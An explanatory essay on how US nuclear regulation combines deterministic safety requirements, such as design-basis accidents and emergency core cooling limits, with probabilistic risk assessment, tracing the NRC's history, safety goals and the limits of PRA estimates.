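# Deterministic requirements and probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear regulation

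## What does a deterministic nuclear safety requirement demand?

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Most of its reactor safety rules are deterministic requirements: a plant must withstand a specified event, or stay within a specified limit, whatever the event's estimated probability. Some of these rules are also prescriptive because they specify how to comply, down to a particular piece of equipment or test interval. Since the 1970s, engineers have also used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often different kinds of accidents would occur and how much harm they would do. The NRC adopted these estimates but kept the older rules, and has since had to work out what to do when the two conflict.

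### Heat after shutdown

A nuclear plant, like a coal plant, generates electricity by using heat to make steam that turns a turbine. The heat comes from fission, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei and release energy and more neutrons. Every commercial plant now running in the United States uses light-water reactors, in which ordinary water flows through the core and carries the heat away. The water also slows the neutrons, which is necessary to sustain the chain reaction.

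Operators can stop fission within seconds by inserting control rods, but the radioactive fragments that fission leaves in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay. At the moment of shutdown, this decay heat is still 6 or 7 percent of full power. For a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts, falling to about 15 after a day. Without water to remove it, decay heat will melt the fuel, so a large part of reactor safety is keeping water on the core for days after shutdown.

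Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the public. The first is the cladding, long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy that hold the uranium oxide fuel pellets. The second is the coolant pressure boundary, which surrounds the fuel and consists of the reactor vessel and the pipes, pumps and valves connected to it. The third is the containment, a strong and nearly leaktight building that encloses the other two. These barriers are an example of defense in depth, the use of successive independent layers of protection so that no single failure or error leads to harm. The layers can include measures other than physical barriers. *PRA* (Apostolakis, 2005), a lecture on the history of risk assessment by an MIT engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, lists four elements: preventing core damage, containment, managing an accident once it has begun, and emergency plans.

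### A short list of accidents

Until January 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The law required it to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but let the agency decide what that meant. According to the NRC's official history, *No Undue Risk*, the AEC at first set few firm criteria, partly to avoid stifling a young industry. It relied on generous safety margins to make up for limited data, short operating experience and limited computing power.

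Because engineers lacked usable probabilities, they picked a small number of serious accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, a ruptured steam line or a control rod shooting out of the core, and required each plant to withstand them. The safety equipment must handle these design-basis accidents under conservative assumptions. Accidents outside the set are beyond-design-basis events, which regulators consider possible but too unlikely to design for in full.

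In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Nourbakhsh, a senior adviser to the NRC's reactor safety advisory committee, points out that regulators were implicitly estimating probabilities when they chose the list of design-basis accidents, though they wrote down no numbers. The rules sort events roughly by how often engineers expect them. A plant will probably lose its grid connection or trip its turbine at least once in its life, and its fuel should come through such events undamaged. For a design-basis accident, which nobody expects at a given plant, the rules tolerate limited fuel damage as long as radiation doses off the site stay under fixed limits. Core melts fell outside both categories. For decades, regulators set few direct requirements for them apart from emergency planning, because they assumed the layers of defense made melts rare enough.

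The choice of accidents also determines which equipment gets special treatment. The federal reactor rules, published online in the eCFR as *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, define equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after a design-basis event to do any of three things: keep the coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit accidents that could give people off site large doses. Such equipment must meet strict quality rules. The accident analysis generally counts only this equipment, so an ordinary pump doesn't count even if it could refill the reactor. The general definitions don't define "design basis event", but the NRC proposed adding a definition in July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

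A plant's licensing basis is the set of requirements and commitments that the plant must meet. It differs from plant to plant because the rules kept changing while utilities were building. Humboldt Bay Unit 3 in California started up in 1962. By 1976, according to the NRC, regulators had ordered 22 upgrades there to address problems it shared with other plants and 42 more to address problems specific to its unusual design.

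### The General Design Criteria

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote much of its accumulated practice into one document, the General Design Criteria. They became Appendix A of the main federal reactor regulations, known as 10 CFR Part 50 or simply Part 50. The notice that adopted them, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, contains 55 criteria and presents them as minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the agency had already approved. Most of the criteria state a function and leave the numbers to the designer.

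Criterion 2 requires a plant to withstand the most severe earthquakes, floods, tsunamis and storms in the historical record for its area, with extra margin because the record is short and inexact. It does not require the designer to estimate how often worse events might occur.

Criterion 17 covers electric power, which the pumps need. A plant must have a supply from the grid and its own supply, in practice diesel generators and batteries. Either supply alone must be enough to keep the core cool after an accident.

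Criterion 35 requires a system that provides "abundant emergency core cooling" after any loss of coolant. The system must work with either the plant's own power or grid power alone, and in each case it must tolerate a single failure.

That last condition is the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. To apply it, an engineer supposes that each component in turn has failed and checks whether the rest can still do the job. The resulting system usually has two or more separate trains, each with its own pump, valves and power supply. If one event disables several components, they count as a single failure. According to Apostolakis, the criterion is meant to achieve high reliability without quantifying it, and searching for the worst single failure teaches engineers how their system behaves.

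The AEC knew the criteria were incomplete. Its 1971 notice left open when designers should assume that a passive part of a fluid system, such as a length of pipe, might fail. The eCFR text of June 2026 still leaves that question open and keeps the 1971 statement that development of the criteria "is not yet complete."

### Losing the coolant

"Abundant" cooling is hard to check. The rule that gives it numbers is section 50.46, which dates from January 1974 and covers loss-of-coolant accidents.

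Such an accident starts when a pipe breaks. The water in a pressurized reactor is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so if the pipe is large, most of the water flashes to steam and escapes in well under a minute. The chain reaction stops without water to slow the neutrons, but decay heat keeps heating the cladding. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) has to refill the vessel and cover the fuel again before the cladding fails.

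Hot zirconium also reacts with steam to form zirconium oxide, hydrogen and more heat. The reaction speeds up as the temperature rises, so past a certain point its own heat can keep it going. Oxygen makes the remaining metal brittle. When cold water arrives, brittle tubes can shatter, and a heap of broken fuel may be impossible to cool. The hydrogen can burn inside the containment.

The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* gives five conditions that the calculated accident must satisfy:

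- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) at any point.
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness anywhere.
- The hydrogen produced is no more than 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling continues for as long as the decay heat lasts.

The temperature and oxidation limits are stand-ins for the condition about the core's shape. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, found that the regulators stated the shape condition separately to guard against unforeseen ways of failing. According to a later NRC staff paper, the commissioners based the limits on their 1973 conclusion that cladding is most likely to stay in one piece if it stays ductile.

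They reached that conclusion after one of the AEC's most bitter public disputes. Some tests and computer models from its own laboratories indicated that the cooling systems might not always work, experts disagreed about the data, and critics charged that the agency's promotional side was interfering with safety research. The hearings still produced strict limits, which did not depend on a probability or settled science. According to the NRC, some reactor designers made significant changes to their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than pay for modifications.

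The limits have not changed since. In 2022 Ralph O. Meyer petitioned the NRC to eliminate the temperature and oxidation limits, and the agency refused in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025). Power Magazine reported that the July 2026 proposal would keep both limits but let applicants justify alternatives to fixed numerical limits. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to take up a final version around the end of the year.

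### A margin without a number

To show compliance, a plant's owner calculates how the accident would unfold, and the rules require pessimistic assumptions at nearly every step.

The owner must consider breaks of many sizes and locations, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe with coolant pouring from both ends, and base the analysis on the worst one. The owner must also assume that the grid connection fails, so the pumps have to wait for the diesel generators to start. The lost grid connection does not count as the single failure, so the plant must also cope with the worst single failure, often a generator that does not start and leaves half the pumps without power. The original approved method for modeling the accident on a computer, in Appendix K to Part 50, adds 2 percent to the reactor's licensed power and 20 percent to a standard estimate of decay heat, along with other deliberately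 pessimistic assumptions.

The 2007 safety analysis report for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona gave a calculated peak cladding temperature of 2,110 °F for the worst break, only 90 degrees below the 2,200 °F limit. If a plant owner finds an error in its model or changes the model, and the calculated peak moves by more than 50 °F as a result, the owner must report to the NRC within 30 days.

Those 90 degrees are only part of the margin. Because the inputs are so pessimistic, the cladding in a real accident would probably stay well below 2,110 °F, though the calculation does not establish how far below. Cladding also does not fail as soon as it reaches 2,200 °F. Nourbakhsh distinguishes the licensing margin, between the calculated result and the regulatory limit, from the strict safety margin, between that limit and the point where the component would actually fail. At Palo Verde the licensing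 margin was 90 °F. The strict safety margin depends on the fuel's age, how much it has oxidized and how fast it cools, and no single figure captures it.

The margin can also shrink without anyone changing a rule. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because research had identified new ways for cladding to become brittle in an accident. Armstrong and colleagues raise a related doubt about fuel that stays in the reactor longer than usual, because many tests of it used a heating rate that was inherited from older experiments and does not represent real accident conditions. The old limits may still be safe, but an unmeasured margin is hard to track as fuel and operating practice change.

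In 1988 the NRC began allowing another way to comply. An owner may now use a realistic model, estimate its uncertainties and show "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. This quantifies the uncertainty about how hot the cladding would get in the specified accident. The broken pipe, the loss of grid power and the failed generator are still assumed, and the rule does not require anyone to estimate how likely they are to occur together.

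### What the method leaves out

A deterministic analysis considers one initiating event and only one additional failure, but real accidents can involve several ordinary failures.

A system can satisfy the single-failure criterion even if its components are unreliable or prone to failing together. In a hypothetical example, two redundant pumps each fail to start once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 tries. Two less reliable pumps, each failing once in 10 tries, would fail together once in 100. Both pairs satisfy the criterion. If 5 percent of the first pair's failures have a shared cause, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each pump, that pair fails together about once in 1,700 tries, roughly six times as often as before, and still satisfies the criterion. The definition of a single failure does cover some shared causes, since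 it counts several failures from one occurrence as one. But the Atomic Energy Commission conceded in 1971 that it had not worked out requirements for systematic failures that affect redundant equipment at the same time.

Operator error can also be the failure that a safety analysis leaves out. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Designers had analyzed small leaks, but not one in which operators cut back the cooling.

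The method's other weakness is that it treats rare and common design-basis accidents alike. The section 50.46 limits apply equally to a small pipe break and to the rupture of the largest pipe, although small breaks are far more likely. Whether to relax the analysis of the largest breaks has long been disputed. As early as 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer attacked the division of accidents into credible and incredible ones. As Apostolakis summarizes his argument, the division makes no sense because the same pipe break can end in a safe shutdown or a release of radioactivity, depending on what else goes wrong. Regulators and designers had concentrated on the large pipe break, but the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that small breaks and routine disturbances contributed most of the risk of a core melt.

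## What does a probabilistic risk assessment calculate, and how far can its numbers be trusted?

In 1967, Farmer proposed that analysts consider the whole range of accidents, from trivial to catastrophic, instead of a short list, and weigh each by how often it would occur. Probabilistic risk assessment grew out of that proposal. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, divides risk into three parts: the accidents that could happen, the likelihood of each, and the harm each would do.

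A PRA can end at any of three levels. Level 1 ends with damage to the reactor core, Level 2 with the radioactive material that escapes from the containment, and Level 3 with the doses and deaths outside the plant.

### From a lost grid connection to a damaged core

Analysts begin with initiating events, which disrupt a plant's normal operation, such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of the grid connection. Each event has a frequency. A frequency of 0.05 per year for loss of the grid connection means an average of 20 years between losses, though two could happen in the same month.

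For each initiating event, the analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety function could work or fail. For example, it may branch on whether the diesel generators start or whether a pump delivers water. Each path ends with the core either cooled or damaged.

The probability at each branch usually comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works backward to its possible causes. Suppose a diesel generator fails to start or keep running in 6 of every 1,000 demands, its circuit breaker fails in 1, its cooling water fails in 1, and it is out of service for maintenance in 2. Any one of these causes the power supply to fail, so the analysts add them and get 10 in 1,000. When several things must all fail, the analysts multiply the probabilities instead. If two supposedly separate supplies need the same valve, the valve appears in both fault trees, and the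 software identifies its failure as a single failure that disables both supplies.

The failure rates come mostly from operating records. Analysts typically use Bayesian statistics to adjust an industry-wide estimate with the plant's own experience. These inputs are the best-tested part of a PRA. According to Siu and colleagues, NRC studies of component records were generally consistent with the failure rates in PRAs, and experts' guesses in early PRAs at how often initiating events occur were too high.

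Suppose that a plant loses the grid 0.05 times a year, that each of its two emergency power trains fails once in 100 demands, and that losing both trains damages the core. If the trains fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is once in 200,000 years.

If instead 5 percent of each train's failures have a cause that disables both trains, such as contaminated fuel, losing both becomes about six times as likely, as with the two pumps in the earlier example. The frequency of core damage from this sequence rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the shared cause accounts for about 85 percent of it. The 5 percent is an assumption for illustration; analysts estimate the share for each type of component from its records.

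| Emergency power | Core damage per year, all failures independent | Core damage per year, 5 percent of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two trains, each failing once in 100 demands | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two trains, each failing once in 200 demands | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three trains, each failing once in 100 demands | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A third train cuts the frequency by a factor of 100 if failures are independent, but by only about 15 percent if the shared cause is included. The result therefore depends mostly on the probability of the shared cause, and analysts have the least data on that probability because shared failures are rare.

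The frequency also depends on the crew, who might restore outside power or connect a spare supply before the water in the reactor boils away. If they fail one time in ten, the two-train frequency falls from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. But if the storm that brought down the grid also blocked the roads, they might fail half the time, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Treating the crew's success as independent of the storm would then underestimate the frequency by a factor of five.

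The later levels continue the multiplication. Suppose the crew fails one time in ten, and in a tenth of the resulting accidents the containment fails early and releases a large amount of radioactive material. The frequency of large early releases is 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If such a release gives someone living nearby a 3 percent chance of dying from acute radiation exposure, that person's risk from this sequence is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or one in 110 million.

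A full PRA adds up the frequencies of thousands of accident sequences. The total for sequences that damage the core is the core damage frequency (CDF), and the total for those that cause a large release before people nearby can evacuate is the large early release frequency (LERF). Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors. The CDFs ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one core damage accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The median LERF, for 55 reactors, was about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

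These totals also depend on what counts as damage. In one major study, analysts counted the core of a pressurized-water reactor as damaged once the water fell to the top of the fuel with no refill imminent. At Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between the fuel's first exposure and its first melting. A model that treats exposure and melting as the same event leaves out anything a crew could do in that time.

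### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published estimates of the harm a major reactor accident could do, but gave no convincing estimate of how likely such an accident was. Congress needed one to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which provides for compensation after a nuclear accident. The commission started a study of accident risk in 1972. A year later, one of its task forces concluded that reactors were too complex for anyone to quantify their risk.

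Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the study with a team of about 40. B. John Garrick, who directed several of the first industry-funded PRAs, attributes much of its success to recruiting from outside the commission. Aerospace engineers already used fault trees, and the team combined them with event trees from decision analysis. The team's report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), came out in October 1975. Besides showing the importance of small pipe breaks, it found that human error, common-cause failures and equipment without safety-related status contributed substantially to risk. Its estimates imply about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, although it did not quantify the contribution of earthquakes, fires or floods.

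In its press release announcing the study, the NRC claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being fatally injured in a reactor accident. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the agency, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

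Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the combination of fault trees and event trees in Rasmussen's study the best available method, provided there was enough data. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were confident that its error bounds were "greatly understated", because the data were often thin, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistical procedures were questionable. They also found that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some cogent criticism from outside reviewers, and that the executive summary described the study poorly and was easy to misuse.

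The commissioners accepted these findings in a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, sent to Congress on January 18. They withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. They told their staff not to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision, but still allowed them to be used to compare designs or rank accident sequences. The commissioners also supported wider use of PRA. The NRC explained, in reply to a letter about the decision, that it had accepted the Lewis report without withdrawing support for the study.

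The accident at Three Mile Island came ten weeks later. Garrick writes that Rasmussen's team had identified that sequence of failures, although for a different reactor and with a different outcome. According to the NRC in the Federal Register (1995), both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA alongside the traditional methods. Three Mile Island was good evidence that PRA could find accidents missing from the design-basis list, but much weaker evidence that its frequency estimates were right, since one accident is compatible with a wide range of frequencies.

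The next big studies came from the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, petitioned the NRC to shut down two reactors at Indian Point, near New York City. The owners of Indian Point and of Zion, a plant near Chicago, paid for PRAs, completed in 1981 and 1982, that examined three expensive additions, including a filtered vent for the containment. Garrick directed both studies. His team concluded that the additions would barely reduce the risk and identified several cheap changes that would reduce it more. The owners had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the studies also improved the method, including its treatment of fires, earthquakes and uncertainty. In 1985 the NRC let Indian Point keep running.

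In 1990 the NRC completed a successor to the Reactor Safety Study, NUREG-1150, with PRAs for five plants. It gave ranges for its results and, together with the industry studies, showed the importance of station blackout, the loss of both grid power and the emergency generators. The NRC later derived its benchmarks for CDF and LERF from the NUREG-1150 results.

### Where 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ come from

A risk estimate does not determine how much risk is acceptable. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the agency's definition of acceptable risk to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, which recommended numerical goals in May 1979 and published a trial set in 1980. The trial set included a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years and limits on both the risk to individuals and the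 total number of deaths.

The commissioners adopted a simpler version in 1986. Its two numerical objectives compare a plant's risk with risks that people already face:

- An average person near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- The population near a plant should have a risk of fatal cancer from its operation no greater than 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

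In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), Travers, the NRC's top staff official, notes that the 1986 safety goal policy statement was not a regulation, though it influenced many regulatory actions.

Checking a plant against these objectives directly takes a Level 3 PRA, which is expensive and hard to keep up to date. The NRC therefore uses CDF and LERF as substitutes. Its staff published the derivation in *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007), and White reworked it in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors.

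For prompt deaths, the staff took an American's annual risk of dying in an accident as 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. One-tenth of one percent of that is 5 × 10⁻⁷. They then needed the chance that a nearby person would die if a large early release happened. The PRA for the Surry plant in Virginia, one of the five in NUREG-1150, gave about 0.03 for the worst such release. Dividing gives the highest LERF that meets the objective:

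LERF = (5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The staff rounded this down to 10⁻⁵, or one release in 100,000 reactor-years.

For cancer, they took the annual risk of death as 2 × 10⁻³, or one in 500, which makes the objective 2 × 10⁻⁶. At Surry, the worst release after people had evacuated gave a nearby person about a 0.004 chance of dying of cancer. Assuming that every core-damage accident would lead to such a release:

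CDF = (2 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year

The staff rounded this down by a factor of five, to 10⁻⁴. The advisory committee had proposed the same figure for fuel melts 27 years earlier, so the calculation does less to explain why the NRC chose 10⁻⁴ than to support the claim that it meets the cancer objective.

White argues that the benchmarks are very conservative because they assume that the worst release dominates the risk. At Surry, the release behind the LERF figure contributed only 8 percent of the risk of prompt death. The contributions White tabulates add up to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about one-thirtieth of the objective. However, both benchmarks are based on one plant's PRA.

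The objectives are also narrow. They limit the risk to an average nearby person, so a plant beside a city can meet them as easily as a remote one, even though an accident there could kill far more people. They do not cover contaminated land or lost homes. LERF is narrower still, because it excludes large releases that come after nearby people have had time to evacuate. At Fukushima, the evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident and the first reactor's release came at about 15, so Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only large early release in history. According to the NRC (1998), the advisory committee recommended in 1996 that CDF become a fundamental safety goal, rather than merely a substitute for a limit on cancer deaths.

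### What the models miss

A CDF usually comes as a single number, even though the uncertainty around it is wide. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose CDF has a 90 percent chance of lying between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as is typical, the median is 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC compares the mean with its benchmarks, which takes some account of the uncertainty because the high end of the range pulls the mean up.

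Published ranges mostly cover uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a pump fails, and generally leave out doubts about whether the model is right and whether the list of accidents is complete. Even so, in most of the full studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues compared, the 95th percentile was at least about ten times the 5th. More recent estimates that plant owners have sent the NRC typically have no numerical range.

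Analysts have often discovered gaps in their PRAs through an event or a later study. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that controlled safety equipment. WASH-1400 gave the fire only a cursory analysis, and the Zion and Indian Point studies later introduced detailed fire models. Most early PRAs covered reactors at full power. A French study in 1990 found that the risk during shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power, because operators take equipment out of service for maintenance while the fuel still needs cooling.

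Japan's PRAs before 2011 had a larger gap. A committee of the U.S. National Academies found that they covered only events that start inside the plant, and generally one reactor at a time. The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled the power supplies of several reactors at once, and three cores melted. A PRA that leaves out tsunamis omits such accidents from its risk estimate, even if its data on pump failures are good.

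Organizational failure is harder to include in a risk assessment. A fault tree treats a pump's failure rate as a property of the pump, but a company that neglects maintenance or tolerates shortcuts can make many components and the people who respond to failures less reliable at once. The failure data average the effects of past management over many plants, so they give little warning that one plant is getting worse. Siu and colleagues also note that the published ranges exclude sabotage and equipment aging.

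Some errors make plants look riskier than they are. To save effort, analysts often start with pessimistic assumptions and refine only the accident sequences that seem important, so their estimates for the others can stay too high. A PRA's total can therefore overestimate the risk from some accidents while leaving out others entirely.

### Predicted and observed accidents

The obvious test is to divide core-damage accidents by the years reactors have run. Several researchers did this after Fukushima, and their results, collected by Siu and colleagues, ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Much of the spread comes from what each researcher counted. Thomas Cochran's 2012 data contain six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the three melted cores at Fukushima, and a partial melt in 1966 at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. That gives 4 ×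 10⁻⁴, eight times the median of the American PRAs. Kaiser counted Fukushima as one accident and left out Fermi 1, which gave 2 × 10⁻⁴. The low end of Kaiser's 95 percent interval was 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, just below the PRA median.

At 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor-year, the world should have had about 0.8 accidents over the period Cochran studied. It had four, even counting Fukushima as one accident. If accidents are independent, the chance of four or more at that rate is just under 1 percent. The American record alone is much less informative. One accident in 3,840 reactor-years is more than the 0.2 expected at that rate, but the chance of at least one was about one in six.

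Critics take the worldwide gap as proof of bias. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites the researchers Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who wrote that statistical studies had "almost universally" found that PRA "dramatically underestimates the risk of accidents".

Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl's design has no American counterpart, and estimates of core damage frequency (CDF) differ by more than a factor of ten among American boiling-water reactors alone. Reactors have also changed over time, partly in response to these same accidents, so the historical rate does not describe the current fleet. NRC staff used this argument in 2015, when a commenter on the license renewal of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted the owner to estimate CDF from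 the accident record.

PRAs from the mid-1990s put the average American CDF at about 10⁻⁴, twice the recent figure. At that rate, the chance of four or more accidents worldwide would have been about 7 percent, which is unlikely but far from impossible. Some of the decline since then reflects real improvements to plants, but Siu and colleagues acknowledge that some of it reflects changes in the models.

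But the reply also makes PRA totals very hard to refute. After any accident, analysts can point to a design difference, a scenario outside the model's scope or a later fix, and each explanation can be true while the next PRA still leaves something out. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt PRA specialists to examine their usual practices. They also argue that the difference between two estimates from the same model is more reliable than either estimate, since many of the same errors affect both. That supports using PRA to compare two versions of one plant, which is close to what the Lewis group recommended in 1978. It gives less support to comparing different plants, or comparing a plant with a fixed limit, because the errors may not cancel.

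The accident record is least helpful for LERF and for new designs. No American plant has had a large early release, and the statistical estimate for American reactors ranges from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, a factor of 50,000. For new designs, Siu and colleagues report CDFs between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The physicist M. V. Ramana calls such figures misleading. One of Ramana's examples is the French company Areva's estimate that its EPR design would have one core-damage accident per reactor in 1.6 million years. At that rate, the chance of even one such accident in Cochran's 15,400 reactor-years would have been about 1 percent.

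## Why did the NRC keep deterministic requirements when it adopted risk assessment?

By the early 1990s NRC staff were using PRA to support new rules and to judge how serious events at running plants had been, but the agency had no common policy on it. The commissioners cited concerns that offices applied the method inconsistently, that the staff included too few specialists, and that the NRC was getting too little for what it and the industry had spent. In August 1995 they published a policy statement, the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), with four parts:

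- The NRC would use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, in a way that "complements" its deterministic approach and supports defense in depth.
- It would use PRA to reduce unnecessary conservatism and, where appropriate, to justify new requirements. Plants still had to comply with every existing rule until the NRC revised it.
- Risk estimates should be as realistic as practicable, and the public should be able to review the data behind them.
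- The 1986 safety goals would help the NRC decide whether reactors in general needed new requirements, with allowance for uncertainty.

The sentence about existing rules is the plainest reason the deterministic requirements survived. An owner whose PRA showed that a requirement did little for safety could argue for changing the rule but still had to obey it.

### What commenters asked for

The NRC received 17 letters on its draft. Six came from utilities and one from a citizens' group, Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy. Twelve supported greater use of PRA and none opposed it, so the commenters disagreed about how far the NRC should extend its use.

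One commenter wanted the NRC to use the safety goals to release plants from unnecessary requirements. The NRC refused because the commissioners had decided in 1990 that the goals should not settle specific licensing decisions. It also declined to use PRA results to define the severity of violations. Commenters disagreed about whether the agency should require every plant to maintain a rigorous, up-to-date PRA or let each owner decide whether to use PRA at all. The NRC left the choice to owners for the time being and said that requiring PRAs would need a formal rulemaking.

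The existing PRAs were a poor basis for relying more on risk assessment. Owners had recently examined their plants for severe-accident weaknesses under a program called the Individual Plant Examinations. In April 1995 the commissioners concluded that the results could not fully support regulatory decisions, and they asked the industry to standardize its methods, assumptions and level of detail.

### What "complements" meant

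The NRC described PRA as an extension of the deterministic approach. A PRA covers more accidents, including those with several failures, ranks them by importance, and takes into account more of the equipment that could stop them. The deterministic rules cover matters that PRA handles badly. The NRC's examples were the effect of management on reliability and "errors of commission", in which operators do something harmful, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the emergency cooling.

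The agency also argued that early regulators had faced just as much uncertainty before PRA, and had compensated with prescriptive rules that they hoped were conservative. PRA exposed some of that uncertainty and gave regulators a way to assess how much it mattered.

This division of labor leaves a conflict unresolved. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, note that the NRC wanted PRA both to relieve the industry of burdens and to strengthen defense in depth. If a PRA indicates that a required layer of protection contributes almost nothing, the first aim favors removing the layer and the second favors keeping it. Saying that PRA "complements" deterministic requirements does not settle which aim should take priority. Kee and Johnson still favor keeping both methods. They quote the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, who warn that PRA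 can draw attention to dangers with meaningful probabilities and away from others.

### Risk-informed and risk-based

The 1995 statement used "risk-based" for many of the practices it endorsed, but the commissioners rejected the word four years later. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) divides risk into the possible accidents, their likelihood and their consequences, as does the later guide by Siu and colleagues. A deterministic analysis explicitly addresses only the accidents and their consequences, because the judgment about likelihood is implicit in the choice of design-basis accidents.

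The white paper defines a risk-based decision as one that rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. The commissioners did not endorse this approach for reactors because the uncertainties were too great, especially about whether a PRA includes every important accident. In a risk-informed decision, the regulator weighs the numbers together with other factors, such as defense in depth, safety margins and operating experience.

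Suppose an owner wants to test an emergency pump every three months instead of every month, and the increase in core damage frequency calculated in the PRA is 10⁻⁷ a year, a thousandth of the 10⁻⁴ benchmark. A risk-based regulator would approve the change on that basis, while a risk-informed regulator would count the small increase in the owner's favor but also ask where the failure rate for the longer interval came from, and whether the monthly test is the main way the crew discovers faults common to all the pumps.

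The boundary between risk-informed and risk-based decisions is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The commissioners allowed probabilistic calculations to show compliance with certain criteria, such as limits on radiation dose. Shirley Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, had asked for that exception to be deleted, but it stayed. The commissioners also placed risk-informed decisions on a spectrum between the purely deterministic and the risk-based, where each decision's position depended on the details of the issue. A regulator could therefore give the PRA anywhere from almost no weight to almost all of it and still call the decision risk-informed.

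The votes and edits on the NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) contain a fuller argument for keeping both methods. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan proposed a passage, omitted from the final version, that credited the traditional system with a large base of experience and with caution, reflected in the question "what if we are wrong". Its main weakness, he wrote, was that it could not quantify how much each component or operator action mattered. PRA could do that, but it could not identify every threat. Where the gaps in a PRA were too large, McGaffigan wrote, regulators could fall back on defense in depth.

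It does keep a more practical reason, that the NRC could not quickly replace so many deterministic rules and would maintain them while it developed alternatives. The NRC still gives this reason in its short history. McGaffigan also expected that some owners would not want a new system and that the NRC would have to run two side by side, but the commissioners left that sentence out too.

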